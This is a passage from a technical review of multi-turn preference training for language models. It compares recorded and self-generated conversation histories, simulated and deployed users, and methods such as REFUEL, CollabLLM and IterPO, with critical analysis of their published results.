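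Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so over many similar pairs the policy learns the difference of 0.1. This is the reward distillation loss described earlier, applied to the scores of finished conversations.

DPO would use only the sign of each difference. With ties left out, the question would win 75% of the time, so DPO would fit a reward lead of $\log 3\approx1.1$. The lead would be the same if the worse conversations scored 0.89 instead of 0.5.

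### What the guarantee covers

Gao and colleagues prove that after $T$ iterations, at least one of the policies $\pi_t$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{H}{\sqrt{T}}+H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

for any comparison policy $\pi^*$ that the training data cover. $J$ and $H$ are again the expected reward and the number of turns, and $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error in fitting the differences in long-term value. The coverage terms $C_s$ (for histories) and $C_y$ (for replies) are the largest ratio between the probabilities under $\pi^*$ and under the current policy.

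Suppose $\pi^*$ always opens with a calm draft and the policy does so once in 100 conversations. Then $C_s$ is at least 100, and the policy gets little practice at what follows a calm draft. Transcripts from a better model could supply that practice. The source of the histories affects the proof only through $C_s$ and $\varepsilon$, so a similar bound should hold for recorded histories, provided the policy still writes both replies and finishes both conversations. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one source over the other. It also assumes that training starts from a policy that picks replies uniformly at random, but the experiment started from a trained chat model and ran two iterations.

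### The experiment

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on requests from UltraInteract, a dataset that emphasizes complex reasoning. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to simulate the user, prompting it to justify its next question before stating it. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores.

For the test, each trained model held five-turn conversations with the same simulated user, beginning from 500 new requests. GPT-4 compared these conversations with the starting model's at each turn, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The published prompt for GPT-4 includes the whole dialogue, so the score at turn five appears to reflect all five turns, not just the last reply.

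The baselines combine several ways of building the data with three losses: DPO, REBEL and RLOO. REBEL is the single-turn regression loss that REFUEL adapts. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each reply's reward with the rewards of other replies to the same prompt. In the table, "last turn" means that training covers only the final reply, and "any turn" means that it covers a reply at a random turn, scored after the policy has finished the conversation. The figures are win rates (%) averaged over the five turns.

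| History | Replies | Turn trained | DPO | REBEL | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | Last | 45.76 | 46.72 | 46.40 |
| Recorded | On-policy | Last | 51.64 | 51.52 | 44.32 |
| Self-generated | On-policy | Last | 53.68 | 54.24 | 48.00 |
| Recorded | On-policy | Any | 52.72 | 54.18 | 50.20 |

REFUEL, which uses self-generated histories and trains at any turn, reached 56.32% after one iteration and 56.64% after two.

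### Separating replies from histories

With DPO, switching to on-policy replies added 5.9 points, and switching to self-generated histories added another 2.0. REFUEL's final score is 3.0 points higher still, but REFUEL also uses a different loss and trains at different turns.

REBEL gives a cleaner comparison because REFUEL uses the same loss. On-policy replies added 4.8 points, and self-generated histories added 2.7. Training at any turn then added 2.1, counting only REFUEL's first iteration. The order hardly matters. Starting from recorded histories, training at any turn added 2.7 points, and self-generated histories then added 2.1. Self-generated histories and training at any turn seem to help about equally and largely independently.

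RLOO is an exception, because on-policy replies lowered its average by 2.1 points. Its score fell at the later turns, by 6.6 points at turn five, but not at turn one. Self-generated histories then raised the average by 3.7 points. But all three last-turn versions of RLOO scored below 50%, worse than the model they started from, so the exception may be due to RLOO not working well in this setup.

REFUEL's second iteration added only 0.3 points, so nearly all of its gain came from conversations that the starting model had generated, which are on-policy only in the looser sense. In the single-turn experiment of Lanchantin and colleagues, by contrast, keeping the replies up to date added 30 points. REFUEL's two large iterations are too few to show what effect frequent updates to the histories would have.

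### The effect grows during the conversation

At turn five, DPO scored 46.8% with recorded histories and replies, 48.8% with recorded histories and on-policy replies, and 52.4% with self-generated histories and on-policy replies. The self-generated histories added 3.6 points and the on-policy replies 2.0, although the replies added more on average across turns. The next table shows how many points each method gained at each turn when self-generated histories replaced recorded ones. The last column compares REFUEL's first iteration with REBEL trained at any turn of recorded conversations.

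| Turn | DPO, last turn | REBEL, last turn | RLOO, last turn | REBEL loss, any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | -4.8 | -2.2 | -3.7 |
| 2 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +5.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +5.0 | +4.0 |
| 4 | +3.4 | +6.0 | +6.2 | +5.2 |
| 5 | +3.6 | +9.4 | +3.6 | +4.8 |

Covariate shift would produce this pattern, since the policy's histories have more time to diverge from the recorded ones. But it doesn't explain the first row, where three of the four methods did worse after training on self-generated histories, even though the policy has no earlier replies at turn one. Conversation length may be the reason. One-turn conversations make up 54% of the recorded data and 20% of the self-generated data, so models trained on recorded histories were trained more on opening replies.

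### Do self-generated histories always win?

In Gao and colleagues' table, RLOO averaged 50.20% when trained at any turn of recorded conversations, compared with 48.00% when trained at the last turn with self-generated histories. This is a counterexample to their statement that methods with self-generated histories "consistently outperform" those with recorded ones. REBEL was nearly tied in the same comparison, at 54.18% and 54.24%.

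Self-generated histories had the higher average in all four comparisons that kept the loss and the choice of turn the same. A developer who can't generate whole histories might recover much of the benefit by training at earlier turns of recorded conversations and letting the policy finish them, though someone would have to play the user from that turn on.

### With user questions written in advance

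The second experiment uses the simplified setup described earlier, in which the user's questions come from existing dialogues. The policy generated new data for each batch of 32, and training updated only the last four layers. GPT-4 compared whole dialogues from the trained models with those from the starting model. The table shows win rates (%). All the replies are on-policy.

| History | Turn trained | Loss | Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | UltraInteract |
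|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last | RLOO | 74.5 | 67.2 |
| Self-generated | Last | RLOO | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Recorded | Any | RLOO | 76.2 | 33.3 |
| Recorded | Last | REBEL | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| Self-generated | Last | REBEL | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| Recorded | Any | REBEL | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| Self-generated | Any | REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

Changing the histories in last-turn training made a difference of 0.5 or 0.6 points on Anthropic's data, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 500 test dialogues. On UltraInteract, the difference was 3.0 points for both losses. This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the main one because all the methods take their user questions, and therefore their conversation lengths, from the same transcripts.

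The scores of 33% and 34% are hard to interpret. Training at any turn of recorded conversations worked reasonably well in the main experiment and on Anthropic's data, but on UltraInteract it made the model much worse than its starting version. Both losses failed in the same way, which suggests a problem in the data or the shared code. Drift from the starting model doesn't explain the failure, since the KL divergence from that model was 61.3 for the failed REBEL run and 62.9 for the successful run with self-generated histories. Gao and colleagues don't explain the failure in their discussion of the results. Until the cause is known, the 45-point gap between this run and REFUEL is poor evidence about the harm from recorded histories.

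### How strong the evidence is

A win rate near 50% from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Averages over five turns are more precise, but less so than 2,500 separate comparisons would be, because the five scores come from the same conversations. The gains of 5 or 6 points from on-policy replies are fairly clear for DPO and REBEL. The history effect of 2.0 to 3.7 points is not clear in any single comparison, but it is more credible because it has the same sign in four comparisons and generally grows later in the conversation. However, those four comparisons share data and could share a bias.

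The recorded and self-generated histories differed in their user turns and length, as well as in who wrote the assistant's turns. In the main experiment, recorded histories contain user turns from the dataset, while self-generated ones contain turns by the same simulated user that appears in the test, so a model trained on them has already practiced with that user. Only 3.2% of the recorded conversations used with on-policy replies (about 2,050 examples) had five turns, compared with 20% of the self-generated ones (about 12,800).

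Graf and colleagues varied the length of the conversations in their DPO data, which gives some idea of how much length alone can matter. The self-comparison score rose from 38.9% with the one-turn data described earlier to 41.6% with at most two user turns and 42.9% with at most four, then fell to 40.9% with the full conversations. These gains of 2 to 4 points over one-turn data are about as large as the history effect in the REFUEL experiment, although the benchmarks differ.

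But a shortage of fifth-turn examples can't fully explain the differences in scores. When REBEL trained on randomly chosen turns of recorded conversations, only about 0.6% of its pairs were at turn five. It still scored 54.6% at that turn, compared with 48.4% for last-turn training on recorded histories, which had five times as many fifth-turn pairs. REFUEL reached 59.4% in its first iteration with about 4% of its pairs at turn five.

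The runs with recorded and on-policy replies also differ in more than the source of the replies. The fully recorded runs used 205,000 examples and the others 64,100. DPO's $\beta$ was 0.3 with recorded replies, 0.03 with on-policy replies and 0.1 with self-generated histories, so the three DPO runs differ in how strongly they keep the policy close to its starting point. These values may have been tuned separately for each run, which would be fair, but the differences make it harder to attribute the gains to the data.

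A better test would use the simulated user's conversations with another model as the recorded data. The recorded and self-generated histories would then have the same user and matching lengths, and would differ only in which model wrote the assistant's turns.

GPT-4's preferences are also weak evidence that the answers are right. In one sample conversation that Gao and colleagues publish, the user asks for the smallest number of square tiles that will cover a room of 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. The REFUEL model converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm and reuses the wrong area through all five turns, and the simulated user never objects. Gao and colleagues correctly present the conversation as an example of concise replies without repeated calculations. But although the model was trained on its own histories, it never catches the mistake or gives the correct answer, which is 13,431 tiles with sides of 7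 cm.

The starting model dates from early 2024 and was soon overtaken by its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 55.4% in the same test without this training, only 1.2 points below REFUEL. At turns four and five, REFUEL beat the 70-billion-parameter model that played the user by 4.2 and 3.2 points, but the larger model was well ahead on average, at 61.2%. A stronger starting model might make fewer mistakes that carry over into later turns, or recover from them better, so the size of the history effect could be quite different today.

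### Later experiments

No direct replication of the REFUEL comparison seems to exist. The closest later test is by Wang and colleagues, whose quadratic bound appears in the discussion of covariate shift. They trained one version of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on fixed histories and another on conversations with a simulated user. Both versions used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of a group of samples.

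In mathematics dialogues, self-generated histories raised accuracy from 85.0% to 89.3%. In document editing, they lowered the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, from 33.8 to 26.1, below the untrained model's 32.2. After fine-tuning the simulated user on example conversations, Wang and colleagues reached 91.5% in mathematics and 34.6 in document editing. Each figure averages three runs, and the mathematics score of 89.3% had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With the original simulated user, interactive training outperformed fixed histories on only one of the two tasks, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it significantly outperforms them. A poor simulated user can evidently lower scores by more than self-generated histories raise them.

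*Iterative Policy Optimization* tests REFUEL's other component, its use of long-term value. It avoids the second rollout by training a separate model to predict $Q$ from logged conversations, so one conversation provides a training target at every turn. Two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B learned to negotiate, one using these predictions and the other treating each turn as a separate problem. Both trained on conversations generated by the latest version of the policy. The score was the value of the final deal, reduced by 10% for each additional turn.

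Long-term value improved scores in five of the six negotiation tasks. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.70 when the agents divided a set of items and from 0.55 to 0.65 when they negotiated a joint project. It rose by only 0.01 in price haggling and fell by 0.01 in the sixth task. These results support REFUEL's finding that looking beyond the current turn helps, at least where the final outcome is easy to measure.

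Evidence from outside dialogue suggests that text by another model is not harmful in itself. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes training a model to continue solutions to hard mathematics problems from a given opening. Llama-3.1-8B improved as much with openings written by a Qwen model as with its own. However, the openings came from selected solutions, and no user responded to them. A recorded conversation that is going well may likewise be useful for training, even if it can't prepare the policy for its own mistakes.

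Self-generated histories can also make the training signal less reliable. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes this problem for students learning from a stronger teacher model. It finds a tension between using histories that are relevant to the student and using histories on which the teacher gives reliable guidance. When the student writes the entire history, the teacher may face unfamiliar situations. Reward models could have the same difficulty. If the policy's first three drafts to the landlord are confused enough, the reward model may be no better than the policy at telling which fourth draft would fix the problems.

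## Getting on-policy conversations from simulated and deployed users

A policy can generate any number of responses to a single prompt on its own, but generating a conversation also requires new user messages between replies. These messages can come from a language model prompted to play the user, a model trained on messages that people wrote, or the real users of a deployed assistant.

Prompting a model to play the user requires no human data and is the most common choice. Training a simulator requires a log of real conversations. Deploying the policy to real users avoids simulation errors, but it is slow and exposes people to the policy's mistakes. A simulated user can also respond to several alternative replies from the same point in a conversation, whereas deployment allows only one continuation because a real user can't forget the reply they have already seen.

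### How a simulator's errors add up

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for simulated users that mirrors their bound for recorded histories. This time the policy $\pi$ stays the same and the users differ. Let $T_{\text{real}}$ and $T_{\text{sim}}$ be the distributions of the next user message, and let

$$\delta_t=\mathbb{E}_{(h,y)}\sum_x\big|T_{\text{real}}(x\mid h,y)-T_{\text{sim}}(x\mid h,y)\big|,$$

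where the average covers the histories and replies that occur at turn $t$ when $\pi$ talks with real users. Each turn adds at most $\delta_t$ to the difference between real and simulated histories, so

$$|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)|\;\le\;R\sum_{i=1}^{H}(H-i+1)\,\delta_i.$$

The limit grows with the length of the conversation exactly as it did for recorded histories.

For free text, the size of the limit means little because $\delta$ counts every difference in wording. A simulator that phrases everything slightly more formally than real users could have a $\delta$ close to the maximum of 2 and still be useful for training. At $\delta=2$ and $R=1$, the limit for five turns would be 30, although the real gap cannot exceed 10. The simulator's errors matter only if they change which replies score best.

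An agreeable simulator can reverse a preference. Suppose a policy is drafting a tenant's email about a failed boiler and can either ask when the boiler failed or invent a date. The reward is 1 if the tenant accepts the email, minus 0.05 for the extra exchange if the policy asks. Real tenants accept the email 90% of the time if the policy asked and 60% if it invented the date, so asking scores 0.85 on average and inventing scores 0.60. The simulated tenant accepts both emails 95% of the time, so asking scores 0.90 and inventing scores 0.95. A preference pair based on the simulated scores would therefore mark the invented date as chosen.

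Training then makes the simulator less accurate. If the tenant can only accept or object, $\delta$ is 0.1 when the policy asks and 0.7 when it invents the date. As the policy goes from inventing the date in 10% of conversations to inventing it in 90%, the average $\delta$ rises from 0.16 to 0.64. A simulator that passed a realism test before training could fail it afterwards.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, so the simulated user's approval doesn't directly raise the reward. But the simulated user has the reference answer in its prompt and may reveal it. It may also accept a wrong answer and end the conversation before the policy can practice correcting itself.

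### One experiment with two simulators

In the experiment mentioned in the previous section, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on two tasks: helping a student solve hard mathematics problems and revising documents for a user with vague wishes. Qwen2.5-7B, either prompted or fine-tuned on example user turns, simulated the user for up to seven exchanges. The offline DPO run used fixed preference pairs built from simulated conversations. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs on 200 test cases per task.

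| Training | Mathematics, accuracy (%) | Editing, BLEU | Editing, tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 2.47 |
| Offline DPO | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 | 2.38 |
| Static histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 3.09 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 4.00 |
| Trained simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 2.27 |

The clearest result is in editing, where on-policy conversations with the prompted simulator hurt performance and training the simulator reversed the loss. In mathematics, results with the two simulators differ by 2.2 points, or about four problems in 200, which is less than the variation between runs. The trained simulator's lead over static histories in editing is also within the noise.

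Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, generated the example user turns, although the paper describes them as human. Qwen3-235B played the user in 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations with the untrained Gemma, and the smaller simulator learned to imitate those turns. The larger model also played the user in the test and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that training with a user like the one in the test helps, but not that the trained simulator behaves like a person.

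The static histories apparently come from conversations with the same large model. This may be why they beat the prompted simulator in editing, since older histories with the right user could be more useful than fresh ones with the wrong user. It also means the mathematics gain from 85.0% to 89.3% involves both a change of user and a switch to self-generated histories.

### Assistants trained in simulation and tested on people

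In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant against several user simulators, keeping the reward and the reinforcement learning method the same. They fine-tuned some simulators on the real user turns of about 269,000 WildChat conversations and only prompted the others. They used real people for testing. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench.

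| Simulated user | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompted, 14B | 55.4 |
| Prompted, 14B, with real opening requests | 59.9 |
| Prompted, 14B, with real openings and varied personalities | 61.3 |
| The same, using a newer 32B model | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 7B, with real openings | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned, 14B, with real openings | 68.4 |
| Fine-tuned, 32B, with real openings | 75.0 |

Using a larger model clearly helped only when the simulator was trained on human turns. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user.

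In the human study, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the simplest prompted simulator beat the untrained assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned 14B simulator beat the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons and the one trained with the prompted simulator in 57.3%.

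This is the best evidence so far that human data improve a simulator. But the study compared the fine-tuned simulator only with the weakest prompted one, which also invented its opening requests. Using real opening requests alone added 4.5 points on WildBench, so they may explain part of the gap. Participants also chose between two assistants' replies at each turn and continued from the one they chose, so later histories mixed replies from both, and nobody had a whole conversation with only one assistant.

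Testing only with the simplest prompted simulator would have hidden the difference between the two assistants. In conversations with that simulator, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. In a similar comparison, the gap widened in longer conversations.

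On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the simplest prompted one was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, and was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the poor simulator did harm in editing but not in mathematics. This may be because the quality of an edit depends more on what the user wants than the correctness of a mathematical answer does.

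Even a frontier model can simulate users unrealistically. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a GPT-5.5 agent completed tasks that required talking with a user and operating software. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82% to 84% of the time when leading models played the user. With two small pretrained Qwen models as users, its success rate was 15 to 16 points lower than with real users.

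Phan and colleagues built a 9-billion-parameter simulator from human conversations, including some in which users had reported the thoughts behind their messages. They also trained it to show 13 awkward behaviors, such as changing requirements and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The simulator-trained agents also did better with all nine unfamiliar users in the test, though these users were simulated too.

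### Simulators tied to an old assistant

A simulator trained on human turns also has a covariate shift problem. The users in WildChat were responding to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As the policy changes, its conversations include contexts those users never encountered, and the simulator has to extrapolate how a person would respond.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting from a point in a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. This gives the simulator's errors fewer turns to build up, but it brings back recorded histories and can end a conversation before the benefit of a clarifying question appears. They also suggest occasionally deploying the policy, collecting new human turns and retraining the simulator.

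A simulator's instructions can also make it react as if it were still talking to the old assistant. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of labeling each logged conversation as a whole and training the simulator to play a user who fits the label. Suppose a tenant was labeled "became frustrated" because the old model wrote heated drafts. A simulator given that label may complain even when a new policy writes a calm email.

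In one of their examples, a shopping assistant can recommend either of two items. Customers buy the first 80% of the time when it is recommended and the second 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labeled "bought something". A new assistant that always recommended the first item would sell it 80% of the time, but a simulator that draws labels from the old log would still show 50%, so any training signal based on sales would not reflect the improvement.

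Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing users by traits that exist before the conversation, such as impatience, or updating the user's state at each turn based on the conversation so far. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator may have a mild form of the problem, because it receives a summary of the user's goal drawn from the whole conversation. A goal depends less on the assistant than frustration does, but it can include requests that ChatGPT's replies prompted.

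Preference training can also make the simulator more realistic. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) used DPO on messages sampled from a simulator, and judged the messages with a classifier that detects simulated conversations. The resulting simulator predicted the failure rates of real mental health chatbots well, but they did not train a chatbot with it.

### Scoring a reply by its simulated continuations

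Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use a simulator to decide which of several replies is best for the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with a prompt that contains the user's goal. After each candidate reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue for up to two more exchanges, and this happens three times. The candidate's score is the average reward of the three resulting conversations:

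$$\text{reward}=\text{task success}+\text{interactivity}-\min(\lambda\times\text{tokens},\,1).$$

A language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for long conversations. REFUEL also scores replies by the conversation that follows, but it simulates only one continuation per reply and runs it to the conversation's planned end.

Averaging over several continuations of each reply makes the labels more reliable. In the earlier REFUEL example, using three continuations per reply instead of one reduces ties from half of the comparisons to 27%, and the question wins 81% of the rest instead of 75%. Stopping after two exchanges saves computation but misses any benefit that comes later.

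CollabLLM builds its offline preference data from conversations between GPT-4o and the simulated user. At each turn, GPT-4o generates several replies, and the continuation scores determine which is chosen and which is rejected. The conversation then continues from the chosen reply. This produced about 2,300 to 2,600 turns for each of three tasks.

The pairs come from interaction, but they can be stored and reused without running the simulator during training, because DPO needs only the log-probabilities of finished replies. Wu and colleagues used the pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B, for which both the histories and the replies are off-policy. The labels are also specific to GPT-4o, because a clarifying question scores well only if the assistant uses the answer well. Llama might learn to ask the user when the boiler failed but then leave the date out of the email.

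A later online stage reduces this mismatch by letting Llama take part in the simulated conversations itself.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Editing, BLEU | Coding, pass rate (%) | Mathematics, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the off-policy pairs. The online stage added 0.4 to 1.0 points, and part of that may come from the extra training. It raised the interactivity ratings more, by 5 to 10 points. Wang and colleagues' offline DPO run reproduces this method with Gemma and showed no gain in mathematics. But Gemma already solved 82.3% of their problems, so it probably had less to learn.

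In a study with 201 people, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. This seems to conflict with the human study by Suh and colleagues, who used nearly the same prompt for their simplest simulated user and found no benefit. CollabLLM's reward measured task success against a reference answer, while the other study used judges' ratings. The assistants and the models playing the user also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. A prompted simulator can evidently be useful in some settings, especially if the reward does not depend entirely on a judge's ratings.

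### Learning from deployed users in batches

*Iterative Policy Optimization* proposes a way to learn from deployed users without a simulator in the training loop. The method, IterPO, works in rounds:

1. Deploy the current policy for days or weeks, and log complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. Give every logged reply a target, which is the final reward reduced by 10% for each turn that remained. If a negotiation ends in a deal worth 0.8, the last reply gets 0.8 and a reply two turns earlier gets $0.9^2\times0.8\approx0.65$.
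3. Fit a value model $Q(s,y)$ that predicts this target from the history and the reply.
4. Have the policy write several new replies to each logged history, score them with $Q$, and use GRPO to make the better ones more likely.
5. Deploy the improved policy and start again.

No one has to answer the new replies in step 4, because $Q$ estimates how the conversation would end. A developer could also use the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a preference pair for DPO.

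A classic theorem supports the method. If the new policy's replies have an average $Q$ at least as high as the old policy's at every history, the new policy is at least as good overall. Using the new policy for one turn and the old one for the rest of the conversation gives an expected result no worse than using the old policy throughout. The same argument applies to the second turn, and so on. However, the condition must also hold at histories that only the new policy reaches, and the log contains no examples of these.

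The experiment used the six negotiation tasks mentioned earlier, with four rounds of 400 conversations each. The table gives average scores over three runs on new scenarios, using each trained method's best round in training. "Best alternative" is the highest score among six other training methods.

| Task | Untrained | Best alternative | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling over a price | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
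| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing a set of items | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Planning a joint project | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

IterPO scored highest on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, it scored below KTO, which learns from replies marked good or bad. Here, replies were marked according to whether the conversation ended in agreement. The gains came from both better deals and shorter negotiations.

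A fixed copy of Qwen-2.5-7B played the deployed users, so the experiment tests the training method but not how well it works with real people. Negotiations also end in a measurable result, whereas a tenant who copies an email and leaves gives no clear sign of whether the email worked. The first policy must also succeed often enough to provide examples to learn from.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* warns about policies that almost always give the same reply. Suppose that in only one of 1,000 conversations, the deployed policy asks how long the boiler has been broken. A batch of 400 conversations then has a 67% chance of not containing that question, in which case $Q$'s estimate of its value is only a guess. If the estimate is too high, training will push the policy towards asking the question without any evidence that asking helps.

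The proposed remedy is to deploy a more varied version of the model, for example by prompting it to use a random tone or reply length. But the outcomes then also depend on the varied version's later replies, so $Q$ no longer measures the value of a reply under the normal policy. One correction is to weight each conversation by how likely the normal policy was to write those later replies, relative to the varied version. If it was half as likely to write each of three later replies, the conversation would count for one eighth. The ratios for whole replies can be much more extreme, which makes the estimates noisy. It would be simpler to vary one reply and then return to the normal policy, because the outcome would still be a fair sample of that reply's value.

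### How a batch ages

A batch of conversations becomes stale as the policy in training moves away from the version that produced the replies. Developers can measure this by how often the two versions would reply differently to the histories in the batch. This is more informative than counting the updates since the batch was collected, because updates differ in size.

Small changes to a model's replies add up over a conversation. If training has changed 2% of replies, about 8% of new conversations will reach the fifth turn with at least one changed reply in the history ($1-0.98^4$). If the developer keeps training on the same batch until 20% of replies have changed, the figure is 59%.

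The developer can replace stale replies by sampling new ones, but replacing stale histories requires new conversations. The value model also becomes outdated, because its scores are based on the old policy finishing the conversation. If the old policy asked the user when the boiler failed and then ignored the answer, $Q$ will give such questions a low score even after the policy has learned to use the answers.

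*Iterative Policy Optimization* cautions that repeatedly improving a policy on one batch can quickly lead it to produce replies unlike those in the data. Its experiments used a new batch in every round, so they don't show how quickly an old one becomes less useful. The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues suggests that replies can be a few updates old without much loss, but its prompts contained no earlier assistant turns that could become outdated.

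### What the conversations cost

The table compares the work needed for a preference pair from a transcript, for a pair from simulated continuations with CollabLLM's settings, and for deployment with IterPO.

| | Transcript | Simulated continuations | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy replies | 2 per pair | Up to 14 per pair | 1 per turn, then several per logged history |
| New user messages | None | Up to 12 per pair | 1 per turn, from real users |
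| Labeling | 1 comparison | 6 scored conversations | 1 outcome per conversation, plus training a value model |
| Waiting | Computation only | Computation only | Days or weeks per round |

Building one preference pair for each of the 2,527 mathematics turns in CollabLLM's dataset would take about 30,000 calls to the simulator, at 12 simulated messages per pair. Paying people for conversations is far more expensive. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues earned $10 per conversation and took 28.4 minutes on average. At that rate, 400 conversations would cost $4,000 and take 189 hours of participants' time.

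Training the simulator takes a modest share of the compute. Suh and colleagues used 120 GPU-hours to fine-tune their 14B simulator and 260 for the 32B one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 7B simulator in under 8 GPU-hours, while training the policy took 128 to 256 GPU-hours per task. A larger simulator also uses more compute for every simulated turn. Training the simulator also requires a log of real users, which is harder to get, and many developers don't have one for their task.

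Relabeling old pairs takes less work than generating new conversations. In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) built pairs for movie recommendation much as CollabLLM did, with a small Llama model as the assistant. They then relabeled the same pairs by how much the user's next message reduced the model's uncertainty about what to recommend. After DPO on the new labels, the share of simulated conversations that reached the right movie rose from 26.6% to 27.9% on one dataset and from 30.0% to 31.6% on the other. These gains are small, but relabeling required no new user messages.

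The main drawback of collecting conversations from deployed users is the time it takes. Four rounds of two weeks each take two months, and a developer who trains for longer on each batch to save rounds is using staler data. Developers can get some labels sooner if the assistant shows two replies and lets the user choose one to continue from, as in the study by Suh and colleagues, whose 283 participants made at least 1,400 such choices. If the current policy wrote both replies, each choice would provide an on-policy pair with a real user's label and a conversation history written by the policy and that user.
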